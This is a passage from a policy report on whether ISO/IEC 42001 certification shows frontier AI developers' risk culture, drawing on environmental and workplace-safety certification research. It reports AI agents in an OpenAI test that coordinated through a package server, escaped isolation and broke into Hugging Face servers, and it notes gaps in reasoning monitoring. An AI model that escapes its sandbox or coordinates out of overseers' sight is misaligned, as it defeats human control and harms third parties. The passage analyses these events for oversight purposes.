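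Most of that effect comes from the adjustment, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 points. The timing is also unclear, because a facility certified late in 2001 counts as certified for both years. Even the unadjusted gap is uncertain, because the paper gives the overall average as 11.4%, which can't be right if the uncertified majority averaged 12.5%. Still, several other statistical methods gave results in the same direction. Potoski and Prakash also suggest a plausible explanation, which is that some facilities break rules because they don't know them, a problem a management system can correct, and that outside audits may discourage deliberate violations.

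A facility can comply with the law and still pollute heavily, so the two researchers also studied emissions. Their *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) covers more than 3,000 facilities and finds that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak swords" of the title are the standard's weak monitoring and penalties.

*The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) separates the management system from the certificate, which neither of the two papers above does. It uses data on 7,899 US manufacturing facilities from 1995 to 2001. It counts a facility as having a working environmental management system if the facility reported production changes that came from sources such as internal pollution audits or employees' suggestions under a formal programme. To judge performance, it compares each facility's toxic waste with the amount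 expected for its size and industry.

Facilities with a working system improved the following year, but certification had no significant effect of its own. Certified facilities performed worse than their industry peers. King and colleagues suggest that poor performers had more need to show customers they were trying to improve. They warn that most certificates were too recent for a reliable estimate, so a benefit may have appeared later.

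The measure counted a system only if it had changed something, so part of the result follows from the definition. Even so, an auditor of an AI developer could use the same idea and, besides checking that there is a reporting channel, ask which changes to models, tests or release dates in the past year began with an internal audit or an engineer's concern.

Results for car-industry suppliers suggest that making certificates compulsory may not lead more facilities to have a working system. Ford, GM and Toyota had announced that they would prefer certified suppliers. Facilities that sold to carmakers were more likely to get a certificate, but King and colleagues found no evidence that these facilities were more likely to have a working system.

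Members of the committee behind ISO 14001 told the US Congress that certification would distinguish companies with superior environmental performance. The data did not support this claim, and King and colleagues see a general problem with it. If a standard helps weak performers, they have a good reason to adopt it, so the certificate no longer identifies the best performers. An AI certificate could similarly help careless developers improve and therefore be a poor guide to which developers are careful.

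### Why the results conflict

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that measured environmental results directly instead of asking managers for their opinion. Eight found that certification was associated with improvement, six found no significant difference, and two had mixed results.

One reason is that certified facilities differ greatly from one another. Aravind and Christmann (2011), a study on that list, found no significant overall difference between certified and uncertified facilities in a sample of 72 in the US. When the study took quality of implementation into account, facilities that had implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones, but poor implementers did not. Whether a study finds an effect can therefore depend on how many good implementers it includes. The problem is worse for customers, because good and poor implementers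 hold the same certificate.

Small samples make the findings harder to interpret. Four of the six studies that found no difference simply compared averages, with at most 126 facilities or firms each. One of them, Zobel's *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016), followed 66 Swedish firms with a management system and 50 without one over 12 years. Zobel accounted for improvements that firms had made before adopting the standard, and still found no significant differences in any of six environmental areas. The design is careful, but a study with groups of this size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

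Even within one country and industry, the measured effect of certification can depend on the outcome studied. According to *Greener standards, cleaner production?*, one study of Indian iron and steel firms found lower carbon emissions at certified firms, while another found no effect on how efficiently they spent money on energy. At 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec, certification was associated with a reduction in one water pollutant but not in another.

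Jeong and Lee (2022), also on that list, found that among 2,690 South Korean plants, certified plants reduced pollution but used energy less efficiently, partly because they installed more pollution-control equipment, which needs power. A researcher who looked only at energy would have concluded that certification did harm. AI developers could face similar trade-offs, for example if a stricter filter blocked dangerous answers but also more often blocked answers to harmless medical questions.

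#### What managers report

Most of the research relies on opinions. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 studies selected from 2,796 candidates. It found that 81% measured environmental effects through people's perceptions, while only 14% used databases. About three-quarters of the studies that identified their respondents had asked environmental managers, who are often responsible for the certified system. Only 12% of studies considered employees' views, and 17% addressed the risk that respondents gave flattering answers.

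| Outcome | Studies that found a positive effect |
|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 of 14 |
| Energy and resource use | 12 of 13 |
| Image and relations with outsiders | 20 of 22 |
| Environmental risks and safety issues | 7 of 8 |
| Waste | 16 of 19 |
| Employees' involvement | 9 of 13 |
| Air pollution | 10 of 16 |
| Water contamination | 2 of 6 |

Certification seems to have improved companies' image more reliably than the quality of the air or water around them. The table counts studies without weighing their size or design, so the result of 14 out of 14 on compliance is weaker evidence than it looks. Managers are also likely to say yes when a questionnaire asks whether their factory now obeys the law more often.

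#### Country and regulator

Nearly half of the studies in the review came from the United States, Spain and Canada, which held less than 8% of the world's certificates. China and Japan held almost 43% of the certificates but featured in only 19% of the studies. Some of the research in China raised doubts about the professionalism of local certification bodies, so results from countries with stricter auditors may not apply in China.

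Regulators also affect what certification can achieve. Potoski and Prakash found that facilities that inspectors visited more often were more likely to seek a certificate. The nine state and federal regulators they interviewed all saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment, though one said that very few regulators would give certified facilities "an auto pass". Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would still work if environmental law were weaker. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors also suggests that regulators matter, since honest audits reduced pollution in a state whose regulator could shut off a plant's electricity.

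#### A recent international study

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* reviews earlier work and reports new results on 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. It uses the share of a company's facilities that hold a certificate, rather than treating each company as certified or not. Each additional percentage point was associated with 0.18% less energy per unit of output in the same year. On that estimate, a company that went from no certified facilities to full certification would use about 16% less energy per unit of output.

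The long-run estimate is harder to believe. It puts the eventual saving at about 5% for each additional percentage point. That implies a company that certified all its facilities would cut its energy use per unit of output by more than 99%, which no manufacturer could do. The estimate is so large because energy use changes little from year to year, and the model turns this persistence into a cumulative effect. In simpler models, most of the links between certification and better results disappear. The study presents its findings as associations, not as proof that certification caused the savings.

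It also found no significant link between certification and the carbon emitted per unit of fossil energy, although certified companies used a larger share of renewable energy. A management system can thus improve the parts of a problem that a company finds easiest to change and leave the hardest part as it was.

### Volkswagen's certified environmental management

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized official emissions tests. During a test, the software switched on the diesel engine's full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

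Volkswagen's factories had held ISO 14001 certificates for years. Each certificate covers how a factory manages its own energy, waste and emissions, so an auditor could find no problems at a plant that built thousands of illegal cars.

Volkswagen had also reported a certified system in technical development, the division that designed its cars. That certificate should have been more relevant to the emissions problem, because ISO 14001 also asks organizations to consider the environmental effects of their products. But the standard didn't require auditors to measure a car's exhaust on the road or examine its engine software. Government authorities were responsible for approving the cars. An auditor who asked whether the division checked its compliance with emissions law could have seen genuine official test results showing that the cars had passed.

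Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. They published their results in 2014, and regulators then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation.

The fraud was also a failure of leadership. In its 2017 plea agreement with US prosecutors, Volkswagen admitted that engineers had objected to the software in 2006 and that a manager had told them to continue and not to get caught. Certification audits in the following years did not uncover this. To learn of it, the auditors would have had to interview one of those engineers without the manager present and ask about something that no requirement in the standard specifically covered.

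One case can't show how often certified companies cheat, but auditors of AI management systems have the same weakness when they rely on test records. The records can be complete and accurate even if the test barely resembles how people use the product, as with the English-only test in the earlier model release example.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

Among the fields with certified management systems, workplace safety is the most similar to frontier-risk culture. In both, people have to notice a danger and report it before anyone gets hurt, often while a manager wants the work finished. The current safety standard is ISO 45001, but most research on the results of certification covers its predecessor, OHSAS 18001.

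*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined whether certified workplaces are safer than others. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes data that combine records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Few studies of management standards have had such good data on both certification and results.

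According to Bureau Veritas, a certification body, the research found that certification attracted organizations that were already safer. BSI reports that the research also found improvement after certification, with cases of injury and illness falling by 20% compared with similar uncertified workplaces, and that the decline held for injuries of every severity.

Only the 20% fall can count as an effect of certification, because these workplaces already had their lead before they were certified. A government considering compulsory certification should expect a fall of at most 20%, and perhaps less, because companies forced to certify may put less effort into it.

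The 20% improvement is probably the best evidence in favour of management-system certification, because it comes from injury records rather than opinions and concerns harm to people. But employers supply the injury figures that the Bureau collects. The true improvement is larger than 20% if certified employers record injuries more carefully than before, and smaller if they discourage workers from reporting them. Bureau Veritas and BSI also sell certification, so they have a reason to publicize good results.

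Other studies are mixed. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety improved at 211 listed US manufacturers after certification, along with sales growth, productivity and profitability. In a study in Iran, safety improved at only one of three certified companies. Three companies are too few to show what certification usually does, but the results show that it doesn't guarantee improvement.

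Lo and colleagues found larger gains at firms with complex and tightly coupled operations. Operations are complex when their parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee, and tightly coupled when a failure in one part quickly spreads to the next. A chemical plant fits this description better than a furniture workshop. A frontier AI developer fits it fairly well too, since a change in training data can alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly and reach millions of users within hours. If the finding carries over, AI developers could gain more than most companies from a management system they actually use. But the firms in the study were manufacturers whose managers could see most of their accidents, so the finding gives only some reason for optimism about AI developers.

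### What safety audits lead companies to fix

An audit can reduce accidents only if somebody changes something as a result. When auditors find a problem, the company agrees on corrective actions, which researchers can compare with the hazard that prompted the auditors' question.

*Do your audits identify critical safety issues?*, a blog post by TapRooT, cites research on 327 such actions, of which only about 16% had a strong connection with the hazard in question. TapRooT sells a method for investigating accidents, so it has an interest in arguing that ordinary audits fall short. An action with a weak connection can also be useful, for example by improving records for the next inspector. But the figure suggests that a company can complete every action on its list and leave most of its hazards unchanged.

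Suppose an auditor finds that the guard protecting workers from a saw's blade is missing. The company could fit a new guard, which directly reduces the danger. It could also add a line about guards to the inspection form, remind staff of the safety policy or update the training slides. All four look like a response, but the last three are cheaper and easier to document.

An AI developer has similar options. If auditors find that testers missed a dangerous capability because they worked only in English, the developer could test the model in more languages and fix what it finds. It could also revise the testing procedure and have everyone sign it, but a signed procedure shows only that the developer has told people what to do next time. Certification auditors are supposed to check whether corrective actions worked, so they can ask for the results of the new tests before closing the finding.

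Accident investigators often blame poor audits after a disaster. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analysed these criticisms in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*. The title calls their method a "counterfactual logic analysis", because criticizing an audit implies comparing it with a better one that nobody carried out. After a valve fails, it is easy to say that the auditor should have inspected it, but the auditor may have had two days and a thousand valves to choose from. They also note that organizations rely heavily on safety audits even though researchers have seldom studied how well these audits work.

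### When certification went with real improvement

Managers' support is the success factor mentioned most often in the 94 studies reviewed by Boiral and colleagues. It appears in 17 of them, employee involvement in 12, and integration of the standard with existing work in 11. These findings fit the leadership and awareness clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 well, but they are weaker than they look because managers supplied most of the evidence and are unlikely to report that they were the problem.

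Companies that wanted a better system for their own reasons generally put ISO 14001 into practice more fully. Some studies found that outside pressure led companies to take the standard more seriously, while others found that it encouraged symbolic adoption. The difference may depend on what outsiders check, as with the Chinese suppliers in the research on quality management.

The standard may also become more effective with time. Most of the eight studies that looked at how long companies had been certified found that it worked better at those with older certificates. This may be because people need several years to change their habits, or because companies that got nothing from the system gave up their certificates, so only the more successful ones were left to study. The research on Moroccan companies found no cumulative gain from repeated recertification, which is a reason not to expect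 much from renewal alone.

The most convincing improvements also involved harms that somebody outside the company was counting. US regulators recorded clean-air violations and toxic waste, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected injury figures. Managers could therefore see whether their system worked, and regulators could act if it didn't. No study has tested how much of the benefit depended on this outside counting, but it is sensible to check for it before applying the results to AI. The comparison is much weaker where a developer counts its own dangerous test results and nobody else sees them.

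### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

None of the outcome studies described here compared how often certified and uncertified sites had explosions, large fires or other disasters. The injury survey used in the OHSAS 18001 research doesn't include deaths, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts separately. Its severe cases are injuries such as a broken leg that keeps someone off work for two months.

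A company can become better at preventing cuts and falls without becoming better at preventing disasters, because measures such as gloves and non-slip floors do nothing about causes such as corroded pipes. The review of BP's US refineries after the 2005 explosion in Texas City criticized the company for treating low injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe.

Hedlund chose a more suitable outcome, rates of fatal and permanently disabling injuries, in a study of the NOSA 5-Star System, a voluntary South African safety programme that gives star ratings based on audits. The study examines how these rates relate to use of the system and to the star rating. Research on ISO certificates usually lacks a comparison like the second, which tests whether auditors' judgment is related to serious harm. However, most fatal accidents at work kill one person, and a company can prevent many of them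 without being prepared for a disaster that kills hundreds.

Researchers have good reason to study frequent injuries, because they need far less data to detect a change. Suppose that a typical site has four injuries a year and that certification reduces this by 20%. If accidents happen independently and the sites are otherwise alike, researchers need to observe about 90 certified and 90 uncertified sites for one year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Now suppose that each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and that certification halves it. This reduction is proportionally much larger, but to have the same chance of detecting it, researchers would have to follow about 4,700 of each for ten years.

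## Whether a certificate can show frontier-risk culture

Frontier-risk culture means the shared habits by which a frontier developer's leaders and staff notice, report and act on risks of severe harm. Because disasters are rare, anyone judging a developer has to look at how its people behave before one happens. Outsiders can assess these habits only through what people do, such as whether they answer an engineer's warning within a week or leave it unread.

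The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists such signs. Developers can follow this voluntary code to comply with the EU AI Act, and one chapter covers severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models. That chapter is available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under its Measure 8.3, signatories promote "a healthy risk culture", and the measure gives seven example indicators of one. The experts who led the drafting name models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of what the chapter covers, so it is fair to judge all three companies by the list.

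### The indicators beside the clauses

The table compares these indicators with ISO/IEC 42001 and adds a question for each that would make it checkable. "Required" means every certified organization must meet the indicator. "Advised" means the indicator appears only in guidance or in an optional control, and "absent" means the standard has no equivalent. Incentives and independence share one indicator in the Code but have separate rows here.

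| Indicator in the Code | A question with a checkable answer | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | What did an executive last tell staff about severe risk? | Clause 5.1, on communicating why AI management matters | Required |
| Staff can challenge decisions about severe risk | Who objected to the last release, and who answered? | Control A.3.3, on reporting concerns | Advised |
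| Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking | Do launch dates affect the pay of people who assess risks? | None | Absent |
| Risk staff are independent enough to judge without bias | Can the head of product overrule or dismiss the head of risk? | None for risk staff; clause 9.2.2 covers internal auditors | Absent |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff know the reporting channels and are comfortable raising concerns | What share of staff can name a channel that bypasses their manager? | Guidance B.3.3, on promoting the channel | Advised |
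| Staff use the channels, and the company acts on reports | How many reports led to a change last year? | Guidance B.3.3, on investigating and responding | Advised |
| Workers hear about the whistleblower policy every year | When did the company last send it to them? | None | Absent |
| The company does not retaliate against people who take risk information to the authorities | What happened to the careers of those who did? | None for outside reports; B.3.3 advises protection for internal ones | Absent |

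Even the one "required" verdict is weak, because executives can meet clause 5.1 by praising good AI management without mentioning severe harm. In the Code's example, by contrast, executives explain a framework that must state which risks the company accepts and what it will do when a model reaches a higher risk level.

The two absences in the middle of the table, incentives and independence, matter most for a company under pressure to launch. A note to clause 4.1 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions "incentives", but it concerns the purpose and use of AI systems, not the pay of the people who assess them. ISO/IEC 42001 allows the head of product to monitor severe risk as well. Measure 8.1 of the Code, by contrast, presumes that a large signatory has defined its responsibilities properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees severe risk and the executive who monitors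 it does not also run research or product development.

The Code is less strict than the table may suggest because its indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory could lack several and still argue that it promotes a healthy culture. The table compares the subjects each text covers and doesn't measure how tightly each binds a company. But signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules, including by demanding information or recalling a model. A certification body, by contrast, can only withhold or withdraw a certificate.

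Under the Code, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions, but ISO/IEC 42001 covers little on culture. A developer could narrow the gap by adopting A.3.3 and copying the advice in B.3.3 into its own procedures. The three items rated "advised" would then become rules that an auditor can enforce. A customer who wants to know whether a developer has done this should ask to see those procedures.

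### The case for the certificate

A certificate can be evidence of culture without measuring it. Defenders of certification can argue that good habits need a structure, and that the process forces a company to build one.

Teams can easily leave a risk with nobody responsible for it. Researchers may assume that security is watching an experiment, while security assumes that the researchers know what their model is doing. In a certified company, somebody must have the responsibility and authority to make the management system conform to the standard, and a designated manager must approve the remaining risks. People tend to read a document more carefully when they have to sign it. If the decision goes wrong, the record shows who approved the risk and when, so nobody can claim that it was never discussed.

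Outside auditors also return every year, so an executive who promised more testers but didn't add any has to explain why at the next audit. Without certification, the only people who remember the promise may be employees who depend on that executive for a promotion.

Certification can also keep up with technology. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London video company, told CEPA that it is hard for prescriptive laws to keep pace with AI, and that standards had given the company a structure for managing risk. A law that named particular tests in 2023 would have missed much of what models can do now, whereas a company can add a new test to its management system soon after it is developed.

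The absence of a certificate can be more informative than its presence. Suppose that half of all developers have a strong risk culture, and that 90% of those hold a certificate, compared with 60% of the rest. Then 60% of certified developers have a strong culture, only slightly more than the 50% among all developers, while just 20% of uncertified developers do. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever certificates are common and developers with a strong culture seldom go without one. A buyer could reasonably ask a large developer without a certificate to explain why it has none.

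### The case against it

Critics can object to the flexibility that Voica praises, because it lets the developer decide which risks are acceptable. Under a note to clause 6.1.1, the organization's role is to "first adopt a vision of risk adapted to its context". A company that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for progress can document that criterion, assess its models against it and still conform to the standard.

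Auditors also examine how a company makes decisions, but they don't judge whether the decisions are good. They can establish that the designated manager saw the risk assessment before approving a release, but a manager who read and understood it could still approve a reckless release without breaking the procedure.

Nearly every determined applicant can probably pass, because the company sets many of the requirements itself, learns in stage 1 what concerns the auditors, and has time to correct even a major nonconformity. This is an inference from the rules, not a measurement. But certification is a poor way to identify careless companies if they can adjust the test and retake it.

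Defenders can answer criticism of the risk criteria by pointing to clause 6.1.2, which requires companies to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves. A company that accepts a terrible risk has to record that decision in a document few executives would want a court to read. Critics can reply that outsiders rarely see the document, and that the clause requires an estimate of likelihood only "where applicable". A developer could argue that no realistic estimate exists for a disaster that has never happened.

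An audit is more likely to catch a careless release decision than a deliberately risky one. Defenders of certification can point out that auditors can follow a release from the test results to the signature, and that a foolish decision often involves a skipped step. But an executive who intends to take a risk has every reason to get the paperwork right.

The defenders' best reply to the objection about pass rates is that most people eventually pass a driving test, yet the test still makes roads safer because learners practise for it. Similarly, a company that prepares for an audit may well end up better organized. This supports certification as a form of training, but a customer who sees the certificate still can't tell a good company from one that barely passed.

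### OpenAI's certificate and the events of 2026

Several events in 2026 tested OpenAI's risk culture. StackPosture, a site that tracks companies' security credentials, listed OpenAI as holding ISO/IEC 42001 certification on 10 June. OpenAI's security page does not date the certificate, but any audit behind the June listing probably took place before most of these events. The events can show what may go wrong at a company that appears to hold the certificate, and whether the next audit could find it, but they can't show that earlier auditors overlooked evidence available to them.

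#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents in the test were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. Instead they exchanged messages through a server for software packages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

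OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for six weeks. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August, and the clauses are ones an auditor could apply.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | Relevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission | 8.1, on checking whether controls work |
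| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | 5.3, on authority; 7.2, on competence |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders took the server offline and blocked several routes | 10.2, on correcting failures |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | 10.2, on reviewing whether corrections worked |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and found another way online | |

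The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

It is doubtful that the certificate's scope covered these tests. OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model behind most of the attack, so that model may not count as one of the "consumer and business AI products and models" in the scope on OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, fits that description better. Auditors could still have examined the tests, because they must check that a client's risk assessment covers facilities the client shares with activities outside the scope. A package server used by many research projects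 might count as a shared facility.

OpenAI's safeguards had a similar gap. The company was monitoring the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and of many models in training, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Protection was strongest where customers used the models, and a certificate based on products is also weighted towards customer use.

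An audit was unlikely to catch the problem in time. If auditors visit once a year on a random date, the chance that they visit in the 43 days between 26 May and 8 July is about 12%. If ten of 2,000 staff knew about the message board, 15 random interviews would have a 7% chance of including one of them, so the combined chance is less than 1%. Reading the log of security alerts would have worked better. An auditor who asked in early July for every alert that staff had decided not to act on would have found the one from 27 June.

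OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can pause or restart a test. Defenders of the standard can argue that it addresses the right problem, because such rules belong in a management system. Critics can reply that OpenAI already had an ISO/IEC 42001 management system and apparently saw the need for clearer rules only after a break-in.

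The remedies also give future auditors a specific rule to check. When one of the most serious alerts arrives, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If OpenAI has made this rule part of its certified system, an auditor could list every such alert since August and compare the response times with the 30-minute limit.

##### METR's investigation and a certification audit

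OpenAI also let in three outside investigators for six days, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had posted on the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

METR's three people spent six days on site, or at most 18 working days, which is close to the 17.5 audit days estimated earlier for a developer with 150 people in AI work. They spent that time on one incident, mostly on one week in July, and used free computing from OpenAI worth about $400,000. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that METR calls unreliable. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. A certification team has to cover a whole management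 system in similar time, so it can't examine any one failure in such depth.

METR took no payment, but it still faced pressure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Certification auditors face a comparable temptation to please the client, but people who read the certificate never see the audit report or a list of its limitations.

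METR's assignment did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, or why on-call staff let the test continue in June. That decision is better evidence of risk culture than anything the agents did, and the public knows about it only from OpenAI. A certification auditor would be entitled to ask about it if the test was in scope, but would have to keep the answer confidential.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

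A month after the Hugging Face reports, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had reported in August that the company was delaying Astra while it reviewed its safety practices.

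The scope is much clearer here because OpenAI had planned to sell the model. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria for unacceptable risk, and clause 6.1.3 requires a manager to approve the remaining risk. An auditor could ask for the test results, the limits in force that day and the name of the person who made the decision.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch is good evidence of risk culture, since cancelling costs money and is hard to fake for an auditor. It is weaker evidence that the certificate shows such a culture, because the standard requires neither alignment tests nor a halt when a model fails them. OpenAI attributed its stricter alignment requirements to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's capabilities. It could have released the model with a manager's signature and kept the same certificate.

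At the next audit, an auditor could still check whether any later Astra model met the limits that GPT-6.1 had missed, or whether the company had relaxed them in between. Customers can't easily find this out for themselves, which is one reason for repeat audits.

#### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The two sides still disagree about why OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called the matter a breach of trust, but gave few details.

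Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 forbids retaliation. The advice in B.3.3 protects people who use the company's own reporting channel, but this dispute is largely about sharing information with outsiders. The Code's indicator might not have helped either, because it mainly covers informing "competent authorities", and METR is not one.

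Clause 5.3 is more useful because it requires top management to ensure that the company assigns and communicates responsibilities and authorities. If Korbak's job included talking to METR, an auditor could ask what he had authority to share and where the company had written it down. If he had broken a clear written limit, that would support OpenAI's account. If no such limit existed, the company would have left him to guess, which could be a nonconformity whatever its motive for firing him. An auditor could pursue this only if the certificate's scope covers safety research on unreleased models, which the public wording doesn't make clear.

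Auditors could also find out who had carried out the investigation and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way. They would be unlikely to establish the motive, because personnel files are sensitive, company lawyers would probably limit what managers could discuss, and a manager who had wanted to silence a critic would not readily admit it.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers fear the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, and that OpenAI has answered this claim. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, colleagues who believe the researchers may keep their next concern to themselves. An auditor could compare the number of internal reports before and after October, though a fall might also mean that there was less to report.

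Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Certification does little to change this as long as audit reports stay private.

#### Changes to the safety teams

OpenAI also reorganized the people who assess severe risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had moved this work into existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety. The previous head, Heidecke, left as the company brought safety and research closer together. The Next Web quotes the argument that the change would give safety a more direct role in launch decisions.

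That argument has some merit, because an independent risk team is useless if nobody consults it. But safety staff may end up working for the people whose projects they are supposed to question. ISO/IEC 42001 permits either arrangement as long as people know their roles. Certification rules require a company to report significant changes in key staff to its certification body, so the auditors may know more about this reorganization than the public does, but the certificate would not show what they have learned.

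### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's certificate dates from January 2025, so on the normal schedule auditors would have returned at least once by early 2026. Anthropic hoped the certificate would further assure partners and the public of the company's commitment to AI safety.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also hacked real systems in tests before release. Clause 8.1 would again apply if Anthropic relied on isolation as a control. Its public statements don't make clear whether the certificate's scope covered those tests. An auditor could look for the first warning and how long it took to reach someone who could stop the test. Those two facts would allow a fair comparison with OpenAI's culture, but the disclosure alone gives little basis for one.

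Public departures are even harder to interpret. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February with a two-page public letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter could mean that people at Anthropic speak freely, or that they have to leave before anyone listens. An auditor checking control A.3.3 would want to know whether Sharma had first raised concerns internally and how the company responded. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI around the same time, and xAI has no publicly known certificate.

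*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that 1,224 employees of several frontier developers signed an appeal for the option to buy time if AI advances too fast to control. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the appeal. This is a mildly good sign, but signing a letter that the employer supports takes less courage than opposing an imminent launch.

Whether Google's certificate can show frontier-risk culture depends almost entirely on whether its scope includes Google DeepMind, which remains unclear. If it doesn't, auditors have no reason to examine how DeepMind tests a model or treats a researcher who objects, and readers can learn nothing about the certificate from a good or bad decision there. OpenAI's failures are the best known of the three companies', but this doesn't show that its culture is the weakest. It published two detailed accounts of the break-in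 and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning, and a company that had kept quiet would look better in this comparison.

### How little these cases can prove

Meta, which has no publicly known certificate, also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic, both on CEPA's list of certificate holders, reported the same kind of failure. That is some evidence that certification does not prevent such incidents, but it can't show whether certification makes them rarer or less serious.

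With so few companies, even a perfect match between certification and the absence of serious incidents would prove little. Suppose three of six developers held certificates and exactly three of the six had a serious incident. If certification made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that those three were the uncertified companies. The real record is far less clear, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported, the certificates' scopes are vague, and the companies differ in many other ways.

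## Evidence of culture that an audit would have to add

Disasters are rare at nuclear plants and oil refineries too, so assessors there study how people behave during normal operations. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also interview staff and read records, but they talk to far fewer people and have no list of the traits of a good risk culture.

### How the US nuclear industry assesses culture

The term "safety culture" entered the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, when an international advisory group concluded that formal procedures needed a culture to support them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encourages plant owners to have a positive safety culture but does not require one (Lochbaum, 2014, *NRC and Safety Culture*). The industry assesses safety culture even without a requirement to have a positive one.

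Assessors start with a list of traits so that they all look for the same things. *Safety Culture Common Language* (Keefe, Frahm and colleagues, 2014) provides shared terms for these traits. One is a questioning attitude, which means people stop and ask when something looks odd. The testers who doubted the English-only test in the model-release example had this attitude.

Staff then answer an anonymous survey based on the traits. They rate statements such as "safety takes priority over production", and assessors compare answers across work groups.

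Interviews help explain survey scores. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* describes six years of research at US nuclear organizations that combined a survey with one-on-one interviews with managers and focus groups with other staff. If maintenance workers trust their managers less than engineers do, a focus group can reveal the incident that caused the difference.

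Assessors also sit in on ordinary meetings, such as the morning planning meeting. They note who speaks, whether anyone questions the schedule and how managers react to bad news. People behave better when watched, but few managers can keep that up through two weeks of daily meetings.

NRC inspectors also collect evidence of culture during their normal work. When they find that a worker did maintenance without an approved work order, they can link the finding to a wider cause, such as poor control of work across the plant. Four findings with the same cause within 12 months count as a theme, and the NRC raises the theme formally if it doubts the plant's efforts to deal with it. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors could do the same with little extra work. Four minor nonconformities are much more worrying together than separately if, in each one, a different team skipped a check to meet a launch date.

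### How survey scores relate to plant performance

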